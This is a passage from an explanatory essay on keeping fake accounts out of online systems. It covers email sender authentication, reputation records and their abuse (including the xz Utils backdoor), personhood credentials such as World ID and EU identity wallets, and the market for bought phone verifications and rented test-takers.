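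*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) vets accounts by friendships between people rather than by conduct. Yu and colleagues reasoned that someone can create any number of accounts but can persuade only a few honest people to be their friends, so the fakes connect to the rest of the network through only a few links. To check a stranger, a member follows a long path of friendships from each of their two accounts and accepts the stranger if the paths cross. Paths from all the fakes must pass through the same few links to reach the rest of the network, which limits how many fakes are accepted.

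Yu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, each mistaken friendship lets in at most one group of fakes, and no group can be larger than the length of a path. In a network of a million people, the path needs about 2,000 steps. Ten mistaken friendships could therefore admit 20,000 fakes, and a maintainer who read one item from each account could read 20,000 bad ones. But a member can also see which accepted accounts belong to the same group, though not which groups are fake. A maintainer who read one item per group would meet at most ten bad ones, but would sometimes group honest strangers together. The proof assumes that attackers can rarely befriend honest users, and later studies of online social networks found that assumption too simple.

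### Email's shift from messages to senders

Email has been moving from filtering messages to vetting senders for longer than any other medium. APNIC's *Not that simple* (2023) explains that email's basic protocol, which dates from 1982, had no way to authenticate a sender. Anyone could send a message in anyone's name, and large amounts of unwanted mail followed.

Filters that score the words of a message catch much spam, but processing every message takes computing power. Fenollosa (2022), in *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years*, argues that large providers save computing power by discarding some mail unread. Their blocklists contain internet addresses, or whole blocks of neighbouring addresses, that have sent spam. Only some of these lists are public.

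Blocklists use numeric addresses because the sender's name on a message is easy to forge. Three later standards let the owner of a domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign, prove that a message came from that domain.

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) is a public record in which a domain's owner lists the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
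- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature to the message. The signature fails if anyone changes the signed text on the way.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches the one that passed SPF or DKIM. Otherwise a spammer could pass SPF with a domain of their own while showing the reader a bank's address. The domain's owner also states whether receivers should deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

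Legitimate mail sometimes fails these checks too. According to *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017), forwarding breaks SPF because the message then comes from the forwarder's server, and a mailing list that edits messages breaks DKIM as well.

The three make it possible to build a record of a domain's conduct, because forgers now have more trouble using its good name and its owner has more trouble blaming forgers for bad conduct. They don't show that a sender is honest, since a spammer can register a domain and authenticate it perfectly.

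In October 2023 Google announced rules for bulk senders, with Yahoo's support. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, wrote that users should be able to "confidently rely on an email's source." According to Google's *Email sender guidelines*, anyone who sends about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts has had to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC since February 2024, while smaller senders need SPF or DKIM. Bulk senders must also offer one-click unsubscribing and limit the share of their messages that recipients report as spam. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* asks for a share below 0.1%, and delivery suffers more once it reaches 0.3%.

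Some parts of a sender's history affect its standing with Google much longer than others. A domain that reaches the bulk threshold once counts as a bulk sender permanently, but a sender whose complaint rate went over 0.3% can ask for help with delivery again after seven days below that rate. In November 2025 Google began enforcing its rules more strictly, including by permanently rejecting messages.

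The rules changed senders' behaviour. According to Kumaran, an earlier requirement for some form of authentication had already cut the unauthenticated messages that Gmail users received by 75%. He said the new rules brought a further fall of 65%, with 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024 (tech360.tv, 2024). These figures count messages that failed to prove their origin, so they measure compliance, not how much spam people saw.

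Much of the compliance was also minimal. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, found that 458,467 of the million most popular domains had a public DMARC record in July 2026, and that adoption had visibly jumped with the 2024 rules. Only 46.9% of these records requested that receivers quarantine or reject all messages that failed the check. Most of the others requested no action, which is all that Google requires. Gmail also still judges content. In 2023 its automatic defences were blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day.

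### Small senders and large mailboxes

Fenollosa ran his own mail server for 23 years and gave up in 2022. He had implemented SPF, DKIM and DMARC and had used the same address for ten years without sending any spam, but large providers still did not deliver his mail. He blames blocklists that cover whole ranges of addresses, so that one sender's spam counts against everyone in the range.

The estimator helps explain why this happens to small senders in particular. A server that sends a few messages a week gives a provider few observations, so its score stays near the starting value. If the provider bases that value on the mail sent from neighbouring addresses, a careful owner can do little to change the score. Juvonen, who had two years of uneven delivery to Gmail and Outlook from his own server, quotes guidance that most providers track an address's reputation only if it sends a significant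 volume of mail. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* adds that, to protect users' privacy, senders may see incomplete data for days on which they send little mail. Google's offer of help with delivery problems is also for bulk senders.

These accounts come from people with a grievance, and one operator in the FreeBSD forum thread *Run Your Own Mail Server* reported no delivery problems. Larger senders complain too. IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions* cites a 2024 survey by the email company Mailgun in which 48% of senders said they struggled to stay out of spam folders, though Mailgun sells a service to address this problem. A 2022 study summarised by SBA Research is better evidence, because Holzbauer and colleagues measured email delivery directly. They found problems between large, centralised operators and smaller ones.

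Fenollosa's proposed remedy is to let blocks expire. A first offence would block an address for ten minutes, the next for a day, then a week, then a month. Addresses would recover if their new owners behaved, and spammers would gain less each time they came back.

The number of independent mail servers has shrunk. Berezin found that 44.6% of popular domains that receive email ran their own server in 2016, and 22.4% did in July 2026. Google now receives mail for 21.8% of these domains and Microsoft for 16.8%, and no other provider has more than 2%. Berezin works for an email marketing firm, but other researchers have found the same trend. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Patringenaru, 2021) describes a University of California San Diego study in which the two companies' share grew between 2017 and 2021. *From Diversity to Dominance* (Seijsener, 2025) found that, in five European country domains, the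 five largest hosts held from 29.1% of domains in Slovakia to 70.1% in Estonia. The largest host in each country was local.

Delivery problems are one reason to move to a large provider, but many owners would also gladly hand over the work of running a server. The decline in self-run servers began long before the 2024 rules, so the rules can't have caused most of it. *Heads in the Clouds* (2021), a study of universities that moved to large cloud companies, points out that these universities may also be outsourcing the decision about which emails reach their staff and students.

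### A record made of earlier readings

Critics can object that reputation is circular because each rating in a record comes from someone who judged an item by its content, so reputation only postpones the work it was supposed to replace. Gmail's complaint rate, for example, depends on recipients looking at messages and deciding which are spam.

One judgement about a sender can inform many later decisions. If fifteen of 5,000 recipients spend a few seconds reporting a message, they protect everyone the sender writes to afterwards. Judgements are also often easier to make later. A maintainer may struggle to assess a bug report on arrival but will know a month later whether it led to a fix. Reputation saves much less work in open source than in email, because a pull request goes to one project and a typical stranger sends very few.

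The saving also comes mostly from choosing which items to open. In the earlier example, a maintainer could accept work unread only if fewer than 1% of the sender's items were bad. Very few contributors ever reach that point, because a sender who started at 0.5 would need 99 good items and no bad ones, and one who started at 0.05 would need 189.

The objection is hardest to answer where the original judges were wrong. Suppose that all of a sender's items are bad but look good enough to fool readers half the time. The sender's score will settle at about 50%, well above the 10% at which reading seems worthwhile, and new readers will keep it there because they are fooled at the same rate. Reputation can therefore still work when skimming no longer separates good work from bad, but only if some readers can tell them apart by reading carefully or by seeing the results.

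### Saving up a reputation and spending it

Someone can also build a good record in order to abuse it once. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned by making honest sales and praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

Jia Tan, the account behind the xz Utils backdoor, began sending the project useful patches in late 2021. Other accounts, which seem to have existed mainly for this purpose, complained that the project's only maintainer was too slow and pressed him to accept help. He gradually gave Jia Tan more control, until the account could publish new versions. The versions released in February and March 2024 contained hidden code, partly disguised as test files, that would have let its author take over some Linux servers remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered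 it after noticing that logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than they should. Nobody has publicly established who ran the account.

The estimator can't predict such a turn because it treats every item as a draw from the same unchanging source. Fifty good patches give a score of 0.98 whether the contributor is sincere or waiting to attack. Yu and colleagues raised this objection to relying on past behaviour, and noted that the eventual damage can far outweigh everything the attacker contributed first.

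How serious this is depends on how much damage one bad item can do. In the running example, a good item brings the maintainer a net 4.5 hours, so an attacker who sends eight good items to earn trust has given 36 hours of value. If the ninth merely wastes half an hour of reading, the maintainer is still well ahead. If it slips through and does 50 hours' worth of damage, the maintainer has lost overall, and a backdoor in widely used server software could do far more damage than that. Kamvar and colleagues made the same distinction about their system, which made it laborious to flood a network with useless files but, they said, did nothing against someone who hides a virus in one upload out of a hundred.

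Language models may make reputation less useful even for saving reading time, because a record consists of work, and models can now do much of that work. Two years of useful patches once took a skilled person many hours, but an agent can write them far more quickly, and its owner can run ten accounts at once. Calendar time is harder to fake, so rules like Lamb's preference for GitHub accounts more than a year old still have some value, although people can buy old accounts. If the patches are good, each project benefits while the accounts build their records, but the records wouldn't show that one person owns all ten accounts.

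## Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is meant to let a site count people without finding out who they are. The site could then stop one person from running ten accounts with ten good records. Asking everyone for a passport could also do this, but the site would then know every user's name.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) requires an issuer to give each eligible person at most one credential. It also requires that the holder appear at every service under a different pseudonym, and that neither the services nor the issuer be able to connect these pseudonyms, even if they pool their records. The credential shows only that the issuer believes its holder is a real person who has not had one before, so it is no more reliable than the issuer's checks.

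Cryptographers have worked on anonymous credentials since the 1980s. Adler and colleagues expect personhood credentials, which are one kind, to withstand better AI because a program cannot appear in person at an office and nobody knows an efficient way to break the cryptography.

### One user, two websites

Suppose Nadia wants to join a discussion forum that allows one account per person and a code-hosting site that allows two open pull requests per person.

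Nadia enrols once. Tobin South, a co-author of the paper, explained in MIT's *3 Questions* that applicants will have to appear in person or already have a relationship with a government, such as a tax number. Nadia shows an issuer her passport, and the issuer checks that the passport hasn't been used to enrol before. Her phone creates a pair of long numbers, a private key and a public key. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the issuer, who adds it to a list of valid keys. The issuer can record that someone has used this passport without recording which key came with it.

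The forum needs evidence that she has a credential. If her phone sent the public key, the forum could compare it with the keys that other sites had seen, so the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof instead. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again, and a friend tells him whether he swapped them. They repeat this twenty times. A friend who saw no difference would get all twenty answers right about once in a million attempts. The man is then convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

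Nadia's phone proves that it has the private key for one of the public keys on the issuer's list. If the list contains 100,000 keys, the forum learns that its visitor is one of 100,000 people.

The forum also has to notice if she signs up twice. Her phone therefore calculates a tag,

tag = H(private key, name of the site),

where H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that nobody can feasibly turn back. The proof covers this calculation too, so she cannot make up a tag. The same key and site always give the same tag, which cryptographers call a nullifier, and the forum opens only one account for each. At the code-hosting site her phone produces a different tag, and nobody without her private key can connect the two. The issuer can't either, because it has only the public key.

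The code-hosting site applies its limit of two pull requests to the account behind the tag. A site can also let each person have, say, three unconnected accounts. The phone then adds a number to the calculation and proves that the number is 1, 2 or 3.

If the forum bans Nadia, it blocks her tag. She can get a new email address and phone number, but her credential will still produce the blocked tag. The ban doesn't apply on the code-hosting site, which can't tell that she is the same person.

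| Party | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | That Nadia enrolled | Which sites she uses, or whether she uses any |
| Forum | That an enrolled person owns the account, and whether that person is banned there | Her name, her key or her other accounts |
| Code-hosting site | That an enrolled person has two pull requests open | Her name, her key or her forum account |

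The proof cannot hide other information that could link Nadia's accounts. Both sites can see her network address, and she may give both the same email address. Her writing may also link the accounts, since a language model can sometimes identify an author from the text alone.

People also lose their credentials. An issuer that kept no link between Nadia and her key cannot cancel the key when she loses her phone, and if it gives her another, she may have two that work. Short expiry periods limit both problems. Adler and colleagues want credentials either to expire or to require a fresh check from time to time. If credentials last a year and an issuer never replaces one early, someone who loses theirs waits six months on average for the next. If they last a month, the wait is about two weeks, but everyone has to renew twelve times a year.

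### Counting people instead of accounts

A limit per person helps only if the unwanted items come from fewer people than accounts. In the running example, five of a hundred items from strangers are good. Suppose a project accepts one item per credential, five different people sent the good items, and the people sending bad items use every credential they can get.

| Who sent the 95 bad items | Items left to read | Share good | Net hours |
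|---|---|---|---|
| 95 people | 100 | 5% | −25 |
| 10 people, with one accepted issuer | 15 | 33% | +17.5 |
| 10 people, with three accepted issuers | 35 | 14% | +7.5 |
| 10 people, with five accepted issuers | 55 | 9% | −2.5 |

Adler and colleagues argue for having more than one issuer, but not many. A single issuer would have too much power over holders and their data. But each person can get a credential from each issuer, so every issuer that a site accepts raises the number of identities one person can have there. In this example, the project could accept up to four issuers and reading would still be worthwhile.

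Personhood credentials would have helped little against the 1,074 accounts in Raskin and colleagues' collection of flagged pull requests if each account had a different owner, but a great deal if a few dozen people ran them all. Nobody knows how many people were behind the accounts. The benefit is clearer for the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on net neutrality, which received nearly 18 million comments generated by bots, according to Adler and colleagues. A limit of one comment per person would have removed almost all of them.

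### Passports, puzzles and age checks

Three familiar checks resemble a personhood credential but do different jobs.

| Check | What the site can establish | Does it reveal a name? | Does it limit accounts per person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Who the user is | Yes | Yes |
| CAPTCHA | That someone or something solved a puzzle | No | No |
| Age check | That the user is old enough | Not necessarily | No |
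| Personhood credential | That an issuer accepted the user as a distinct person | No | Yes, for each issuer |

Some national identity cards use similar cryptography for the opposite purpose, to identify the holder. Estonians, for example, sign contracts online with theirs, and the signature has to show who signed. Sites that ask for a photograph of an identity card collect far more information than they need to confirm that a user is a person, and AI can now fake such photographs.

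A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as reading distorted letters, that was meant to be easier for people than for programs. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), which proposes a part of the web open only to clients that a person vouches for, reviews how CAPTCHAs failed. By 2010 people were solving them for as little as one dollar per thousand, and a program can now pass every challenge in one widely used version with no more attempts than a person needs. Even a CAPTCHA that only people could solve wouldn't limit how many accounts someone could open, since at the 2010 price 10,000 sign-ups would cost ten dollars.

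An age check can be as private as a personhood credential, because a user can prove they are over 18 without revealing anything else. But one adult can use it for any number of accounts.

### What the issuer relies on

An issuer needs a way to tell that an applicant is a person and has not enrolled before. Adler and colleagues call this method the root of trust, and they disagreed about which root of trust is best.

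Government documents are the most practical basis for personhood credentials where people have them. Many passports contain a chip with data signed by the issuing state, so a credential issuer can check one without trusting a photograph. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation*, a University of Maryland dissertation, describes how to build anonymous credentials from existing government documents. The credential issuer still has to handle people who hold two passports, and it depends on the honesty of the states whose documents it accepts.

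Biometric scans measure a part of the body, such as the iris or a fingerprint, and can reach people without identity documents. But an issuer has to compare each applicant with everyone already enrolled. If two people's scans match by mistake once in a billion comparisons, an honest applicant compared with 18 million people has a 1.8% chance of being wrongly refused, and one compared with eight billion would almost certainly be refused. With one mistake in a trillion comparisons, the chance of refusal among eight billion falls to 0.8%. Biometric systems therefore need extremely accurate measurements, and their accuracy may differ between demographic groups. People must also trust the scanner. Worldcoin published its scanner's design, but that doesn't show that a particular machine follows it.

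A social graph relies on enrolled people to vouch for newcomers, as PGP's web of trust did. Vouching can be good evidence that someone exists but weaker evidence that they have enrolled only once, since a person with separate circles of friends could get a credential through each. The First Person Project takes this approach. Its credentials are based on personal trust relationships instead of biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *First person credentials next solution in line to solve proof of personhood*.

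In-person events can limit each person to one credential because nobody can be in two places at once. At a "pseudonym party", everyone who wants a credential gathers at the same hour and leaves with one token. This needs no documents or scans, but it excludes anyone who cannot travel that day, and parties in different towns have to take place at the same time. Adler and colleagues mention such parties mainly as a way to find the first trusted members of a social graph.

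*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) combines two of these roots. A trusted authority issues a personhood credential, which attests that the holder is unique and can include basic attributes such as age. People then give one another relationship credentials, which record real-world dealings and build a reputation. The paper defines security through ideal functionalities, a standard method in cryptography in which a protocol is secure if cheats can do and learn no more than they could if a perfectly honest referee ran the system. Its efficient constructions meet this standard for resisting Sybil attacks and for keeping a person's activity in different places unconnected. These security guarantees don't cover an authority that enrols the wrong people. The relationship credentials also bring back vouching, which again favours people who already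 know members.

### World ID

The largest system of this kind is World ID, from the project formerly called Worldcoin. Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI, conceived the project with Max Novendstern and Alex Blania. Applicants go to a device called an Orb, which photographs their irises. Their phones can then produce a zero-knowledge proof with a tag. Adler and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, thanked an employee of Tools for Humanity, which develops World ID, for contributing to their ideas. They said that their paper did not endorse World ID, and they did not assess whether it met their two requirements.

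World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, and SecurityBrief later reported World's figure of nearly 18 million verified people in 160 countries. Worldcoin Foundation's *The New World ID* (2026) reports more than 450 million uses, or about 25 per person. These are all World's own counts. Eighteen million people is about 0.2% of the world's population, so a site that required the credential would turn away nearly everyone. World has struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

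World relaunched the system in April 2026. According to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*, a credential previously worked only with the device its owner had used at enrolment. Accounts now work on several devices, and users can replace their keys and recover access. Each service gets its own proof instead of a persistent identifier that services could compare.

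The new partners use it for different purposes. Tinder shows a badge on the profiles of verified people in Japan, the United States and some other markets, and the band Thirty Seconds to Mars plans to reserve tickets for verified people on its 2027 tour. Zoom's version compares the photograph from the Orb with a live selfie and the picture on the call to confirm that the expected person is speaking. This goes beyond a personhood credential because it identifies an individual.

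In October, World made a separate World ID app available in more than 150 countries (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). The app handles three kinds of proof. "Proof of Presence" needs only a quick check on the phone, and "Proof of Attributes" confirms details such as age or nationality from government documents. Only "Proof of Human", which still requires an Orb, is meant to show that the holder is unique. A site that accepts the phone check therefore gets something closer to a better CAPTCHA than to proof of a unique person. World also launched tools for banks that month (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026).

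Regulators have objected mainly to the collection of biometric data. Kenya suspended World's enrolment in August 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting data in March 2024. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that some governments had lifted their restrictions. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority barred payments for iris scans.

### Europe's wallets and the Clear Human Web

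The European Union is basing digital identity on government documents. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer residents at least one free digital identity wallet, an app that stores official credentials, by December 2026. The wallet holds the owner's person identification data, a set of data unique within the member state. A European Commission discussion paper accepts that proving possession of this data would be enough to indicate that the holder is human, provided a rate limit prevents reuse.

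The wallets do not yet meet either of Adler and colleagues' requirements. If a wallet presents its data in the ordinary way, two sites can recognise the same credential. A user can also delete the pseudonym a service knows and create another, so the service cannot limit each person to one account. From 24 December 2026, any organisation that wants to query a wallet must register, which is impractical for every forum and blog.

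Porcelli, an independent researcher, proposes putting one registered issuer between the wallets and the web. The issuer checks a person's wallet and signs a fixed number of tokens, k, for a period such as a month. It signs them blind, as someone might sign a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper to mark a sheet they never see. The browser spends one token to start each session at a participating site. The site can verify the signature without contacting the issuer, and the issuer could not recognise the token even if the site showed it.

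Porcelli asks for five properties and works through how seven kinds of adversary could undermine them, from a curious site to the state.

| Property | What it requires | Main weakness with today's wallets |
|---|---|---|
| Admission by persons | A person vouches for every visit and every site | An issuer could sign tokens without checking anyone |
| No identity | Nobody learns who reads or publishes what | A state that runs an issuer can see who holds tokens |
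| Unlinkability | Nobody can connect two visits by one person | Network addresses can connect them |
| Bounded multiplicity | One person is at most k visitors to a site per period | One person can enrol under several pseudonyms |
| Delegation tolerance | A person may let a program act within their quota | A program that rents the tokens looks the same |

The limit on identities is also loose. Someone who starts ten site sessions a day needs 300 tokens a month, and nothing stops them from spending all 300 at one site and appearing there as 300 visitors. If a site accepts several issuers, the limits add up:

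visitors per person ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ.

A site also receives no lasting tag, so it cannot ban anyone for the rest of the month, as Nadia's forum could. Porcelli describes an ideal version with a tag for each site and k = 1, which would allow such bans but depends on features that no wallet offers yet. The version without those features could start once the wallets exist and an issuer registers. It would be better at keeping out undeclared crawlers than at stopping a determined person from posting under many names.

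### A person who hands over the keyboard

The holder of a personhood credential can post a chatbot's essay from a verified account. The credential is still valid, because a person enrolled and owns the account. Porcelli's scheme also gives publishers a badge, which has the same limit. It shows that a person vouched for the site, but not that the person wrote the pages or that the pages are honest.

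A personhood credential limits how much one person can post, regardless of quality. At curl, it could restrict each reporter to one report at a time, but it couldn't help Stenberg choose which report to read. For that, a project needs reporters to have reputations, which they can build under the pseudonym the credential gives them on the project's site. The credential also makes a bad record harder to abandon, because the same person cannot start again under a new name.

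A credential holder may also let an agent post for them. Adler and colleagues see this as a benefit when the site allows it, since the agent can show that a real person stands behind it and the site can suspend that person's credential if the agent misbehaves. A limit of two pull requests per person would have stopped Francia's coding agent, but GitHub's per-account cap would have too, since the agent used only his account. The credential matters when an owner gives each of twenty agents its own account, because the per-person limit would cover all twenty together.

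World makes a similar argument for its business, saying that a site can stay usable by limiting use per person, because the number of agents could keep growing while the number of people stays finite. But the credential gives little help to a site that wants no agents at all, because it cannot distinguish a person from a program the person is running. The site would have to look for other signs, such as activity at every hour of the day.

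### Who cannot enrol, and who decides

Adler and colleagues list four areas of risk: equal access, free expression, checks on the power of issuers and sites, and robustness to attack and error.

Access is the most immediate problem. About 850 million people, roughly one in ten, have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential based on one. Porcelli's scheme excludes people who live outside the EU and anyone without a phone that can run a digital wallet. World ID does not require identity documents, but applicants have to get to an Orb and let it photograph their irises.

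A reader who excludes these people loses little. In the running example, if one in ten of the five good strangers could not enrol, the maintainer would lose about two and a half hours' worth of work per hundred items, while each person excluded would lose access to the whole site. The maintainer therefore has little self-interested reason to accommodate people without identity documents.

Adler and colleagues suggest that sites keep the credential optional for basic services and that several issuers offer different ways to get one. Optional checks can still put pressure on people. Adler and colleagues expect the owners of trustworthy AI agents to verify them voluntarily, which would make unverified agents look suspicious. Similarly, once most honest users of a forum have a credential, other members may mistake a refugee without one for a bot.

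Credentials could also discourage free expression, because a dissident who is able to enrol may be afraid to. If her government issues the credentials and the system works as designed, the government cannot find her posts, even with the forum's help. But it knows that she enrolled, and that alone may attract attention if only forty people in her town did. Adler and colleagues accept that people may stay silent just because they fear a link between their posts and their names. Few users can check the cryptography themselves, so the protection depends partly on experts they trust.

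In a scheme with signed tokens, the issuer could also try to mark a user by signing her tokens with a key it uses for no one else, so that every site could see which tokens were hers. Porcelli proposes publishing a list of each issuer's keys and having the user's browser refuse any others. This helps as long as someone she trusts maintains the list.

A government that issues credentials can refuse someone a credential or decline to renew it. Under Porcelli's scheme, revoking a user's identity data would stop her next batch of tokens, but the tokens she already has would work until their period ends. Shorter periods protect users who lose their phones, but they also let a hostile issuer cut someone off sooner. A user's best defence is another issuer, provided that her forum accepts it and her government hasn't blocked it, for example by keeping its scanners out of the country.

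Holders depend on private issuers too. The digital identity company Yoti stopped offering its ID app in Spain on 10 September, after the country's data protection authority fined it €950,000 over biometric data. Rijo (2026), in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*, reports that existing users keep the app but no longer get updates. An appeal could bring it back to the app store. The authority was protecting people's data, but the app's users had no part in the dispute.

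Adler and colleagues propose audits, open-source software, strict limits on stored data and democratic oversight of issuers. Audits matter most against an issuer that invents people. A government could add 100,000 fake keys to the public list of keys and use them to outvote or drown out its critics on every forum that accepts its credentials. The forum couldn't tell these accounts from real people, because the privacy that protects dissidents also hides fake accounts. The list would expose the fraud only if it held more keys than the country had eligible people. If 6 million of a country's 10 million adults had enrolled, 100,000 extra keys would not stand out.

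The SybilGuard paper raised an older objection, that hardly any authority could win the trust of every user in the world, and that requests for sensitive information would scare many users away. Porcelli answers that the state already holds this information and that the sites would never receive it. That should reassure people who trust their state. People who don't could use another issuer if the system has several kinds, but each site would then have to accept that one person may have several identities.

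Ordinary fraud is the last of the four risks. A dishonest site could pretend that a user's credential needs renewing and ask for a photograph of their passport. Applicants could try to enrol twice, and thieves could take other people's credentials. Expiry dates and fresh checks limit the damage in each case, but they work less well against a holder who sells the credential.

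## Selling and renting credentials

The holder of a credential can let someone else use it without breaking its cryptography. The site still receives a valid proof that an issuer accepted a person, but a different person, or a program, now does the posting. This matters for the third premise of the argument for vetting sources, that identities are harder to fake than text, because people don't need to fake identities if they can buy genuine ones cheaply.

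Credentials change hands in four ways. In a resale, the holder gives up the credential permanently. In a rental, the holder keeps it but lets someone else use it for a time. Under coercion, someone such as an abusive employer or relative takes control of it through threats. An issuer can also sell its mark to anyone who pays, without first checking what the mark seems to certify.

| Transfer | Who uses the identity afterwards | Safeguard it defeats | What can still help |
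|---|---|---|---|
| Resale | The buyer alone | A careful check at enrolment | Asking the original holder to appear again |
| Rental | The renter, with the holder on call | Repeated checks | A limit on what each person can post |
| Coercion | Whoever makes the threats | Deposits and penalties, which assume that the holder has a choice | A way to cancel the credential in private |
| Issuer sells its mark | Anyone who paid | Every check on holders | Sites and readers who stop trusting the issuer |

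### The price of a phone number

Most websites ask for much less than a personhood credential. They text a code to a phone number and open an account for whoever enters it. Vendors keep thousands of SIM cards and virtual numbers and sell the codes they receive.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes the first global index of these fees. The researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the ten busiest. They calculate prices from four vendors at a time and keep others in reserve. According to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*, a program collects the price and stock for each combination of country and platform and gives more weight to prices with more stock behind them, so an unusually cheap offer of a few phone numbers hardly changes the average. The underlying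 paper in *Science*, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

Between July 2024 and July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Worldwide, a verification cost an average of $0.10 for X or Instagram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. One of the researchers, Jon Roozenbeek, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

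These are asking prices, and a paid verification may fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference comes from the type of number, because many platforms recognise and block virtual numbers but can hardly tell a vendor's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's. If vendors charge for failures, then at the average US price of $0.26 a working account costs about $1.24 with the first provider and at most $0.29 with the second.

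The researchers also looked for signs of political demand by tracking prices for eight platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. Prices rose an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts display a phone number, so anyone posing as a local voter needs a local number, while a Facebook account opened in one country can post about an election in another. The pattern fits influence campaigns, although the price rises don't show who was buying.

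Governments can raise these prices, but vendors can switch to other countries' numbers. After Russia banned third parties from registering accounts, vendors stopped offering Russian numbers by September 2025, but those operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. The United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and the index should show whether it works.

### When an identity pays for itself

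Suppose a sender gains g from each item, can send n items before a site bans the account, and pays P for the identity. Buying it is worthwhile if

g × n > P.

If a sender gains one cent per item, an identity breaks even after 10 items at the British price of $0.10, after 26 at the US price, and after 493 at the Japanese price. A site can therefore defend itself by making identities expensive or by banning quickly. If it bans every account after the first bad item, the sender has to gain more than P from that item to profit.

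One cent may be too low, since the index's methodology page cites a 2022 finding that about ten euros bought 200 fake comments, or roughly five cents each. At that price, ignoring other costs, a seller recovers the cost of a British number with the second comment and of a Japanese number with the 99th. Platforms have not made n small enough to end the business. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on communication and propaganda, buys fake engagement every year to test whether platforms detect and remove it. In its sixth test, it found that manipulation was still widely available for purchase.

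The gain can also be much larger. If a false vulnerability report has a one in ten chance of earning a $100 reward, it is worth an average of $10 to the sender, which would cover the price of even a Japanese phone number.

Identities based on a phone number clearly fail the third premise for an open-source project. A hundred of them cost $10 at the British price, and they were already cheap before AI made text easy to produce. If each identity sends one pull request that takes half an hour to read, the maintainer loses 50 hours.

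### People for rent at Idena

Idena tried to make identities that nobody could fake or sell. This blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, launched in August 2019 to give every person one account, one vote and an equal share of new coins. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reconstructs its history from public transactions and messages between participants. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman own its coins, so they had an interest in finding that its tests worked, but not in finding what went wrong afterwards.

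Every one to three weeks, all participants logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of photographs in two orders, one of which told a story. Because everyone took the test at once, one person could rarely keep up two accounts, and very rarely three. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that programs failed to create fake accounts before May 2022. A test of this kind would be harder to build now that programs can solve many puzzles meant for people.

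To discourage sales, Idena locked 20% of everything an account earned. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw these coins, but doing so closed the account. A seller could therefore keep a copy of the key, take the buyer's money and then withdraw the locked coins, leaving the buyer with nothing. Older accounts had more coins locked, so they were riskier to buy. The buyer also had to pass the next test. Idena discouraged the sale of invitations in a similar way, by letting the seller later close the newcomer's account and take its locked coins. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that these measures undermined the trade in accounts.

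Operators rented people instead. As the network grew, groups of accounts began sending their spendable coins to the same address at the same time, which suggested that one program held all their keys. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who took the tests for pay in local currency. Some operators gave participants altered software that hid the secret key from them. The locked coins could not deter this, because the person who passed the tests often had no key and so could not cheat the operator.

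The business was profitable. A test took about 15 minutes including preparation, and an account earned between $1.60 and $98 per round, with a median of $14. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median wage at $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. An operator at the Russian rate paid about $0.55 in wages per test and could keep about $13.45 of the median $14 reward.

Some operators replied that they were providing a service, because an account earned its full reward only if its owner kept a computer running and the software up to date. Members of some pools may well have understood and welcomed the arrangement, but transactions alone could not show which pools these were. Idena added warnings to the test images, but they had little effect.

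In March 2021 Idena let accounts join pools openly, with one vote for each pool. This made many pools visible, but it also made them cheaper to run. If a pool has a accounts, each earning rewards r and costing t in participants' time, and a computer costs n to run, its profit changed from

a(r − t − n) to a(r − t) − n.

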